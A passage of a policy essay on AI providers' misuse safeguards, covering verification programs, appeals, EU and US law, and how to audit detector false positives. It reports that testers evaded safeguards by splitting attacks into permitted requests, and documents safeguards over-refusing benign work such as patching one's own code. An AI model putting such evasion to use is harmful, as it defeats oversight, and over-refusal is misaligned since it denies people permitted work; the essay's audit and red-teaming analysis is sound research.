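A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the program's terms describe no appeal. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists general reasons for refusal, including a business that isn't mainly defensive, an identity that Anthropic can't confirm, and customers in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. It also lists an organization's legal environment, in particular the risk that somebody could compel the organization to share its access, which applicants can do little about. Anthropic doesn't commit to telling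 rejected applicants which reason applied, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an approval rate. The waiting times are targets, and Anthropic says it is missing its target for Red Team Access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a much faster decision under the older version of the program, when a researcher blocked in the morning was approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals favored people with public work tied to an organization, such as conference talks or credits for finding vulnerabilities. One quick approval is weak evidence of the usual wait, and people without such a record may have fared worse.

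### Exemptions for biology and at OpenAI

Biologists waited longer for an exemption than security professionals did. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By August it had enrolled the first participants in a program for life sciences professionals, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, while other biologists remained limited to Opus models. In early September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) still described the program as invite-only.

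Anthropic now says the Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. As in cybersecurity, verified users get a different model, not Fable with looser safeguards. Mythos traffic normally falls under the 30-day retention rule.

Anthropic exempted some users by hand before either program existed. It examined whether their organizations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how they protected information. Anthropic now applies similar tests to many more people through the new programs.

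OpenAI's counterpart for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who applied to both companies' cyber programs, calls them similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. When OpenAI launched its program in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity through ChatGPT, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could request an invitation. Codex reroutes suspected cyber requests to a weaker model. Verified access stops this rerouting, but users still may not create malware or test systems without authorization. OpenAI has said it may limit access to its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention, since it can't see how they use them.

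OpenAI is more selective in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, so independent biologists can't apply. OpenAI checks each institution's biosafety and security controls before giving it access.

Google doesn't appear to have a public program of this kind for Gemini. Developers can adjust some of its filters, such as the one for harassment, but this doesn't let penetration testers prove who they are.

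### Is vetting worth the cost?

The best argument for vetting is that it supplies information no detector can get from the request. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request came from an attacker and not an authorized tester are

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{request})}{P(\text{tester}\mid\text{request})} = \frac{P(\text{request}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{request}\mid\text{tester})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{tester})}$$

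If an attacker and a legitimate user would write the same words, the first fraction on the right is 1, and no improvement to the detector can change that. Vetting changes the second fraction. Suppose one in 50 unverified people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, compared with one in 5,000 verified people. If the provider answers only verified people, each request it answers is about a hundred times less likely to come from an attacker.

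Some users disguise who they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through US servers, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. An ID check makes it harder to disguise oneself as the first researcher did. The requests through the platform may help explain why providers also want to know whom their customers serve.

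Some users will find it harder than others to qualify for access, though. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalog of publicly known vulnerabilities. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A skilled, honest tester with a new one-person firm may therefore be refused because the firm is less than a year old and has only one tester.

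Client work requires another approval. The program normally covers only an organization's own systems, so a testing firm must get its tier and then register its service, which takes about another week. If Anthropic met both targets, the firm would wait three weeks. A large company with an in-house team doesn't need the second application.

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the Estonian developer behind ./techtipsy describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the developer's own product, with a one-line fix, before the safeguards stopped it from continuing. The developer objects to waiting days, handing over an ID and giving up any retention exemption to protect a product they already control, and argues that criminals will simply use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

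The complaint about retention is too broad under the current terms, since some organizations can keep their exemption. The argument about criminals is strongest where open models can do the same work. If criminals can already exploit a flaw with an open model, blocking Claude protects nobody and only delays the person repairing it. The argument is much weaker for attacks that only the best models can carry out. Vetting therefore seems justified for Red Team and Specialized Access, although requiring two certified testers is a crude test of trustworthiness. Vetting is hard to justify for patching one's own software, which Anthropic doesn't intend to block.

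### Appealing a suspended account

A suspension is more serious than a fallback because the user loses access to every model and perhaps to their past conversations. Anthropic asks people who think it banned them by mistake to fill out an appeal form, which its Safeguards team uses to investigate. In its appeal instructions, Anthropic doesn't give a deadline or promise detailed reasons.

OpenAI's terms let users appeal to its support team. Google's terms let users appeal the loss of a Google account. Google also promises advance notice and a reason where reasonably possible, with exceptions such as when there is a risk of harm or a risk to an investigation. Neither company's terms set a deadline for the decision. A user whose Google account is suspended can lose access to Gemini and also to any email and files in the same account.

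In all three companies, the people who decide the appeal work for the company that imposed the suspension.

### Why a detector's score is hard to answer

To contest a decision, a user has to answer the reason for it, but a probe produces only a score. Anthropic could give the user every activation and weight behind that score without telling them anything they could dispute. Telling them that their score was 1.4 and the limit is 1.0 would only restate that the probe flagged the request.

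A label may not describe why an SAE feature was active this time, even though having labels makes these features look more promising. If the provider tells the engineer that a feature for "exploit development" fired, the engineer will naturally reply that they weren't developing an exploit. But the feature may have responded to the layout of a crash log, in which case the reply is true but doesn't address why the feature fired. Academic formatting caused similar errors in Bricken's classifiers.

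A more useful method is to remove parts of the session and run the detector again. If *S* is the detector's final score, the effect of passage *k* is

$$\Delta_k = S(\text{whole session}) - S(\text{session without passage } k)$$

Suppose the engineer's session scores 1.4 against a limit of 1.0. Removing the engineer's question only lowers the score to 1.3, but removing a log file that Claude opened lowers it to 0.3, so the log file put the session over the limit. The engineer can now explain that the file came from their own server, or leave it out and try again.

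The test has to use the whole detector, including any text classifier, because a passage that barely changes the probe's score may greatly change the classifier's. The test can also mislead when either of two passages is enough to trigger a flag, because removing only one leaves the score above the limit and neither appears to matter. The reviewer should therefore also remove passages in groups.

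A usable explanation would include the rule, the material that set off the detector, whether the request was prohibited or only blocked as part of the safety margin, and what could change the result. For the engineer, it might read: "We blocked this under our rule on exploit development. The main cause was a log file, not your question. Our rules allow you to repair this flaw, so you can ask for a review." The provider should instead tell the penetration tester that the detector worked as intended and that only verification will help, so that the tester doesn't file a pointless complaint.

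This detail would also help attackers. A provider could limit it to verified users, or show the full analysis only to a reviewer and give everyone else the rule and the source of the problem.

### What European law requires

#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most suitable remedies, but they may not apply to AI assistants. Article 17 requires a hosting service to explain certain restrictions it imposes because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. These restrictions include suspending an account or part of the service. The explanation must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision.

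Articles 20 and 21 go further, but bind only online platforms. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use only automated tools to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to reach a decision that doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties.

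The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users at their request. An assistant that saves conversations and files arguably does this, although its main job is to generate new text. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public. Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover a private conversation with Claude, because it isn't shared with the public, but they might cover features for publishing chats or custom assistants. Classifying an assistant as a search engine wouldn't help users, because Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't apply to search engines as such.

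Even if an assistant counts as a hosting service, Article 17 fits a suspension better than a fallback. It applies when the provider acts because the user's content is illegal or against its terms. When Anthropic blocks a request within its safety margin, it often believes the request is harmless. It could therefore argue that it hasn't accused the user of breaking any rule and owes no statement of reasons. The users with the strongest complaints would then lack this protection.

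#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects individuals but not companies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

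Courts have read these rights fairly broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to Anthropic's flags if a company that builds on Claude closed customers' accounts because of them. Also in 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after automated fraud checks. The court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so a provider can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every ban without investigating.

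The most useful court case for explaining a detector's decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Removing the log file and scoring the session again gives this kind of explanation. If the provider claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the provider's interest in secrecy against the user's right to an explanation.

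Most blocks probably don't affect users significantly enough to qualify. Getting a slightly weaker answer from another model isn't comparable to losing a loan or a job. A freelancer who loses an account they need to earn a living has a stronger case, as do people who are shut out of necessary tools for weeks by repeated flags.

#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only when somebody uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. It doesn't include detectors that screen coding requests, so an engineer whose request a model refused couldn't use Article 86 to get an explanation.

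### What US law offers

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. The main relevant federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

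A visible fallback that the provider has announced is hard to challenge on either ground, because users know about it and can go elsewhere. The hidden restriction at Fable 5's launch was easier to challenge, because users couldn't avoid a harm they couldn't see, and most wouldn't look for the policy in a 319-page system card. Anthropic could answer that it had disclosed the policy and dropped it within days. No court appears to have decided whether secretly weakening an answer breaks the law.

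Users can't sue under Section 5, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. State consumer laws often allow private lawsuits, but some cover only purchases for personal use, which would exclude most professional developers. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A provider's terms may also limit damages or require arbitration.

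The FTC has investigated AI companies since at least 2023, when its inquiry into OpenAI became public. That inquiry concerned data security and the harm that ChatGPT's false statements could do to people's reputations. The agency's 2026 inquiry into AI companies isn't publicly known to cover hidden or mistaken restrictions.

### From block to remedy in Estonia

Blocking the Estonian developer's one-line repair was a mistake, because the repair was benign work under Anthropic's rules. The developer also wanted to adapt published attack code to see whether it worked against their own services. That is closer to confirming a vulnerability, which Anthropic assigns to Defense Access.

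Feedback was the only remedy Anthropic offered for the first problem, and the developer might not have received a reply. For the second, the developer could have applied for Defense Access as an individual, which Anthropic aimed to decide on within two days. After a refusal, the developer could have reapplied a week later, so a second decision would have come about 11 days after the first application if Anthropic met its targets. If approved, the developer could have used Mythos and escalated any further mistaken blocks.

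The developer could also have asked for the relevant personal data and an explanation under the GDPR. Anthropic would have had a month to respond, or up to three months for a complex request. Asking at once would have made sense, because Anthropic normally deletes Fable traffic after 30 days. The next steps would have been a complaint to the Estonian data protection authority or a lawsuit. But a single block probably isn't a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and an outside body under the DSA would probably have found that Claude isn't a platform.

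In the end, the developer used open-weight models hosted in the EU, including GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw and to help repair it and check the repair. Had Anthropic closed the account instead, the legal route would have been more promising. The developer could have appealed through Anthropic's form and demanded a real human review under Article 22 and, if Claude counts as a hosting service, a statement of reasons under the DSA.

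### From block to remedy in the US

Suppose an online shop hires a developer who runs a one-person company to test its website. Fable refuses to help the developer write a working exploit and switches to a weaker model. Reporting a false positive won't help because Anthropic intends this block.

The developer applies for Red Team Access as a business, through an API account. The company has a recent CVE credit in its own name, so the lack of a second certified tester doesn't disqualify it. While Anthropic considers the application, it may grant Defense Access, which doesn't cover the test. If Anthropic grants Red Team Access after two weeks, approval for client work takes about another week. Using the access for the shop before then would violate the program's terms and could get the company removed.

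If Anthropic refuses, the developer can reapply after seven days. No federal law entitles the developer to a reason. The developer can file a complaint with the FTC, but the agency doesn't resolve individual disputes. A state lawsuit would probably fail because Anthropic discloses that it blocks penetration testing on Fable. The developer's last option is again to use another company's model or an open-weight one.

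A hidden restriction would give the developer a stronger legal claim, but one that is harder to prove. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable's answers, the developer might have missed a serious flaw, delivered a faulty report and lost the fee, which would be a financial loss caused by something the provider concealed. But the evidence would be in Anthropic's logs, and the developer might not suspect anything until the shop was hacked months later. By then, Anthropic would normally have deleted the conversation.

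## What evidence providers should publish for an audit

If a provider secretly weakened a user's answers, the user would need the provider's logs to prove it. An auditor with evidence from those logs could find such errors for thousands of users at once. Audits work best when they test specific claims, and four claims matter most to the people a restriction might affect.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
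|---|---|---|
| The restriction covers only its stated category | A written category with borderline examples | Regular flags on a topic outside the category |
| It wrongly hits few people | Flag rates by domain, language and customer type; flags labeled by experts, with confidence intervals; counts of appeals and reversals | A group with a high false positive rate |
| It does what the provider says | Results with the restriction on and off | Weakened answers where the provider announced a fallback |
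| It has not widened since the last report | A dated log of changes to the threshold and scope | New flags on old test requests, with no log entry to explain them |

### The stated category and its borders

The four tiers of cybersecurity work that Anthropic published in July are a good example of a written category. Anthropic also lists topics that fall outside its cyber classifiers, such as game cheating, CAPTCHA solving and web scraping. An auditor can turn each item into test requests. If the cyber classifiers regularly flag questions about web scraping, they cover more than Anthropic says. The auditor also needs to know which classifier fired, because Anthropic blocks some of these topics with separate classifiers.

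Written rules also help settle disputes about test results. When Trajectory Labs attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1, it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic rejected one because the model had only found and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. Outsiders can judge that decision because the policy is public.

Anthropic gives a few examples of restricted frontier AI development, but none of permitted work that comes close to being restricted. A pair of examples would be more useful, such as a pretraining pipeline for a classroom model and one for a model that needs ten thousand chips, with a sentence explaining why one is permitted and the other restricted.

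The scope of some categories also changes even when no one edits them. Fable's rule covers vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find, so it covers less whenever a competitor improves. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks includes an example of a similar effect. Getting a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A provider that defines a category by comparison with other models should date the definition and name those models.

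Publishing borderline examples could help people evade the detector, and Anthropic's own tests partly support this objection. In the other ten candidate breaks, Trajectory Labs split an attack into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows. A detailed list of permitted requests would make attacks easier to split this way. But the attackers gained little. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a weaker model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well on their own.

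A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules with clear examples and hold back the prompts nearest the boundary until the provider replaces the detector. Until then, outside experts can review the withheld prompts in confidence. Anthropic already consulted outside experts when it rewrote its biology rules in August. Some risk would remain after the prompts are published, because the replacement detector may have been trained on much of the same data.

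### Who is wrongly restricted

An overall rate can hide much of what an auditor wants to know. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, scored Fable 5 once with fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall index barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The detectors must have stopped at least about 38% of those questions.

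Providers should break flag rates down by domain, language and type of customer. Flag rates are easier to produce than false positive rates, which require someone to judge whether each case was legitimate. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 legitimate cases with none of them flagged. Five domains, seven languages and three types of customer make 105 groups, so showing this for every group would take about 630,000 cases.

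A provider can publish flag rates for all 105 groups and have experts label a sample of flags only where the rate looks unusual. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 1,200 flags, the work takes 600 hours, or $90,000 at $150 an hour. That is a modest cost for a company the size of Anthropic or Google. A small provider could label fewer flags and report wider confidence intervals.

Appeals provide an easier but weaker check. A provider should report how many appeals it received and decided, how many restrictions it reversed, and how long its decisions took. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so the reversal rate isn't the same as the false positive rate. But if the reversal rate jumps from 20% to 60% in one domain, something probably went wrong there.

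Figures from different reports are comparable only if the test stayed the same. Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate for Fable 5 on claude.ai of 0.49% in its June system card and 0.59% in its September one. It attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", but the setup also changed. In June, Anthropic described its Fable 5 results as including the classifiers and the switch to another model, whereas in September it ran these tests without its production safeguards. Anthropic was right to retest Fable 5 alongside the new model. It should also number its test sets and state which safeguards were on.

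### Whether the restriction works as described

If a provider says that flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, the auditor can check which model answered and whether the user saw a notice. To measure the harm, the auditor can supply legitimate tasks that the detector flags and have the answers compared blind, with the restriction on and off. For steering, this test is needed at every strength the provider uses.

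It is harder to show that a provider isn't also weakening answers in some way it hasn't mentioned. The three methods that Anthropic named in its original plan for Fable would leave different traces. A modified prompt appears in the full list of tokens the model received. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so they no longer match a registered copy. Steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone, but the auditor can detect it by running the same tokens through the registered model and comparing activations:

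$$\mathbf{r}_t = \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{live}} - \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{rerun}}$$

Without steering, the difference **r** is zero at every token, apart from rounding error. If the provider added a vector at some layer, **r** at that layer is the vector multiplied by its strength. The auditor has to choose which live requests to record, since a provider that chose them could turn steering off first.

### Whether the restriction has widened

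A falling flag rate doesn't prove that a restriction has stayed the same or become narrower. Suppose an old detector flags 1,000 of an auditor's test requests. Its replacement releases 600 of them and flags 100 that used to pass. The provider can truthfully announce 50% fewer flags, yet 100 requests are newly restricted. For every update, the provider should report both numbers:

$$\text{change in flags} = \text{newly flagged} - \text{newly released}$$

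The auditor should keep the test requests secret so that nobody trains on them, and should add new ones as people start using models for new kinds of work.

Each entry in the log needs a date, a description of the change, the reason for it and its effect on the test requests. It should distinguish a new rule from a new threshold, since a new rule changes which flags count as mistakes. Anthropic warned developers in June about its stricter cyber classifier. Counts of newly flagged and newly released requests would have shown them how much disruption to expect.

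Providers don't always know when their own detectors are failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it hadn't noticed earlier. A detector that blocked too much could also go unnoticed, especially in a field with few users. Sending the same test requests through the live system every day would catch many failures of both kinds.

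A provider may not want to publish a new threshold while attackers can use it. It can still commit to the log entry in advance with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. The provider publishes, on the day of the change,

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\ \text{entry}_k,\ \text{random string}_k)$$

The provider can publish a fingerprint of each log entry combined with a random string, then reveal the entry and the string months later so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint. Until then, the random string prevents outsiders from finding the threshold by trying likely values. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before, so rewriting an old entry would change all the later ones. Auditors can use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody altered the log afterward, but they still have to test the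 live system to check that the log was complete and that the detector matched it.

### What the law already requires

| Law | What it requires | Does it reach false positives? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | A yearly public report on content moderation, including the error rate of automated tools | Yes, if it covers the assistant |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | For the most advanced models, a safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | No, it concerns severe risks from models |
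| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Barely; it requires disclosure of general restrictions on use |

Article 15 of the DSA requires transparency reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Online platforms must also report complaints, the median time taken to decide them and how many decisions were reversed. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language. These duties cover much of the evidence needed to support a claim that few people are wrongly restricted.

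The DSA has two weaknesses here. Article 15 and the law's individual rights cover an AI assistant only if it counts as an intermediary service, which is unsettled. Article 15 also doesn't define "rate of error". If a platform made 100,000 automated decisions, users appealed 2,000 and the platform reversed 1,000, it could report an error rate of 1%, even though half of the appealed decisions were wrong and nobody checked the other 98,000.

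The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must show that their safeguards withstand attack, but they don't have to report how many harmless requests those safeguards stop. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation, but the purpose is to check the provider's compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks.

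SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also requires developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on using a new frontier model. A restriction like the one on frontier AI development arguably qualifies, though a general description would probably be enough to comply. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that wouldn't cover a misleading false positive rate.

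SB 53's redaction rules would suit an audit of false positives well. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor or court can later check whether the redaction was justified.

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and the Code of Practice, which may help explain why its system cards contain far more about dangerous capabilities than about wrongful blocks. In June, it voluntarily offered the US government early access to test its models and safeguards. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but made no comparable promise about reports of wrongful blocks.

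### How much access an auditor needs

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Whether the claims are specific and consistent | Whether they are true |
| Black-box testing, with only requests and answers | False positives on the auditor's own requests, if blocks are visible | Errors on real traffic, and the cause of a bad answer |
| Logs | Flag rates, notices and changes on real traffic | Anything the provider didn't log |
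| Activations and detector weights | Why a request scored high, and whether steering was active | How often errors occur, without a sample of traffic |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't study a system's parts separately and may reach misleading conclusions. It recommends access to weights and activations, and to documents about how the developer built and tested the system. The argument applies strongly to a two-stage detector, because a black-box tester can see that the system blocked a request but can't tell whether the probe or the text classifier was at fault.

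Black-box testing is more useful for visible restrictions than the paper's title suggests. A tester doesn't need the model's weights to see that the provider blocked a request the tester knows is harmless. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, found that Fable 5 triggered a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly science questions. Outsiders could run the same requests on every provider's models, which would let them compare companies in a way that published figures don't allow.

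Black-box tests have practical problems too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the test's private questions for 30 days. The provider can also retune a detector the day after a test. Where repeated flags lead to a penalty on the whole account, as at OpenAI, a tester who sends hundreds of security questions may end up measuring the penalty rather than the detector. Auditors need accounts that are exempt from retention and from such penalties but are otherwise treated like any other account.

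#### Logs and customers' privacy

Only logs record what happened to real users, but they contain customers' code, health questions and business plans. Auditors can do much of their work from aggregate results, without reading individual logs. Anthropic already uses a language model to grade samples of security traffic, with a method that reports only aggregate results. An auditor could write the grading instructions, receive the results, and have experts check the model's grades on sessions from customers who agreed to take part. Those customers may not be typical, so the report should give their results separately.

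Totals can also expose people. If a group contains only three organizations, its flag rate may reveal what one of them is working on. This is a real danger for frontier AI development, where Anthropic expected a small share of organizations to produce most of the affected traffic. The provider can merge small groups in the public version and give the auditor the full breakdown.

Anthropic normally deletes Fable traffic after 30 days, so an auditor who arrives at the end of a quarter would find most of that quarter's traffic gone. The provider therefore has to draw the random sample before deleting the traffic. Anthropic also plans to let business customers keep the stored data in cloud systems that only those customers control. This protects their secrets, but an auditor would need permission from each customer, and those who refuse could have the most sensitive work.

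An auditor can check whether a log is complete by sending requests from ordinary accounts and then looking for them in the log. If the auditor sends 600 requests and all of them appear, the log probably omits less than 0.5% of such requests.

#### When unpublished evidence changes the verdict

Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much confidential evidence can matter, though they concern catastrophic risk rather than false positives. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic had rightly called the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the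 public evidence suggested.

The terms of that review were weak because Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but when a company can veto reviews, readers can't know how many it has blocked. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

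Confidential access can also work across competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same assessment of AI agents used inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For an earlier review, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version, with an appendix showing readers what had changed.

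The researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on this kind of access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if outsiders have to trust opaque judgments, and that companies seldom make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. This is a strong objection to confidential verdicts on whether a model might escape control, because there is no settled way to measure that.

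False positives are relatively easy to measure. If a provider claims that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of legitimate security requests, an auditor can check by counting how many it flags in a sample. The conversations have to stay confidential, but the claim, the method, the sample size and the result don't, so the auditor should publish them rather than report only that the rate is acceptable.

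Auditors need activations and detector weights to find the cause of errors, such as a probe that reacts to formatting, or to rule out hidden steering. They rarely need them to count errors. Because a copy of the weights would help attackers, auditors should work on the provider's machines and take away only the results. They should use black-box tests and logs routinely, and add internal access when the results look odd or the provider uses a restriction that users can't see.

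### A specimen report

The specimen below describes an invented cybersecurity detector, and all of its numbers are made up.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Period | July 1 to September 30, 2026; 40 million requests |
| Category | Writing attack code for software flaws. Blocked: turning a published flaw into a working exploit. Allowed: explaining or fixing the flaw |
| Restriction | Fallback to a weaker model, with a notice. No steering, hidden prompt or fine-tuning |
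| Flag rate | 0.06% overall; 0.05% in English and 0.08% in other languages; 0.03% in consumer apps and 0.09% for business customers |
| Recall | 94% of 2,000 harmful test requests, give or take 1 point |
| Loss on wrongly flagged tasks | The main model solved 74% of 300 tasks and the fallback model 61%, a loss of 13 points, give or take 5 |
| Appeals | 1,900 received; 1,800 decided, in a median of three days; 1,170 reversed |
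| Threshold log | August 12: lowered after a jailbreak. Of 10,000 fixed test requests, 31 newly flagged and 4 released |
| Retraining log | September 3: new harmless examples. 6 newly flagged and 48 released |
| Scope log | No changes |
| Outside check | The auditor found all 600 of its own requests in the log, and no sign of steering in 200 reruns |
| Withheld | The threshold and the closest borderline prompts, until the detector retires. Fingerprints published on the day of each change |

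Two outside experts labeled 400 flags from each domain, using the provider's written rules.

| Domain | Requests | Flags | Share of flags that were wrong | False positive rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 400,000 | 18,000 | 20% | 0.93% (0.75% to 1.1%) |
| Other programming | 15.6 million | 4,800 | 60% | 0.018% (0.017% to 0.020%) |
| Everything else | 24 million | 1,200 | 90% | 0.0045% (0.0044% to 0.0046%) |
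| Total | 40 million | 24,000 | 31.5% | 0.019% (0.017% to 0.021%) |

The false positive rate is 0.019% overall but about 50 times higher for security work. Precision, however, is better for security work, where most flags are right, than for everyday subjects, where nine in ten are wrong. A provider could make its detector look good or bad by choosing which measure to publish, so the report needs both the false positive rate and precision.

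The appeals entry is also more informative when read alongside the labels. The detector made an estimated 7,560 wrongful flags, and the provider reversed 1,170 decisions, so at most about 15% of the wrongful flags were corrected. The log shows that the August change affected some previously unaffected people, and that the September retraining more than offset this overall, though perhaps not for the same people.

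Providers should publish recall alongside the false positive rate, because a provider can reduce false positives by catching fewer attacks. Ideally, they would give both rates at several thresholds, so that readers could see how many more attacks would be missed if the provider blocked less. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, while its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests.

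### How the Fable system cards compare

| Specimen entry | Fable 5 card, June | Fable 5.1 card, September |
|---|---|---|
| Written category | General descriptions, with a few examples for frontier development | Detailed for cybersecurity, through the published tiers |
| Flag rates | None for harmless live traffic | Charts of block rates for two samples of security traffic |
| Language and customer type | No breakdown for the detectors | No breakdown for the detectors |
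| Labels | None for harmless requests that the detectors flag | By a language model; the text gives no sample sizes |
| Effect of the restriction | Cyber performance close to Opus 4.8 | Cyber performance close to Opus 4.8 |
| Appeals and reversals | None | None |
| Log of changes | A dated changelog for the document | A comparison with Fable 5, but no dated log |
| Outside check | Several groups, looking mainly for harmful requests that get through | Same |

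The September card is clearly better on false positives. Anthropic measured blocks on harmless security work and compared several models on the same samples, including where Fable 5.1 did worse. It also stated the new rule on vulnerability searches plainly enough that an auditor could test it in an afternoon without internal access.

The June card has the better record of changes, because its changelog gives the date Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction. It also lists spelling corrections, so Anthropic evidently thought small changes were worth recording. But the changelog covers changes to the document, not the detector. Its last entry, from June 25, predates July's stricter cyber classifier.

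The outside tests are extensive but almost entirely about attacks. For the September card, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and described Fable 5.1 as "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks." That counts as a success in a test of attacks, but a security engineer might object to it. The June card includes one outside finding directly about wrongful restrictions, from the testing company ALICE, which noticed inconsistent blocking of marginal dual-use requests. The card gives no count or examples. ALICE and most of the other outside groups also mainly tested a variant of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5, so it isn't certain that Fable's users met the same inconsistency.

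Anthropic could fill several of the gaps without new research. Its API already attaches a category to most refusals, so it could count flags by category and type of customer. It must already have the absolute counts behind the percentage reductions it has announced for each update. Labels from outside experts and a count of reversed decisions would take more work. To count reversals, Anthropic would first have to start ruling on individual complaints.
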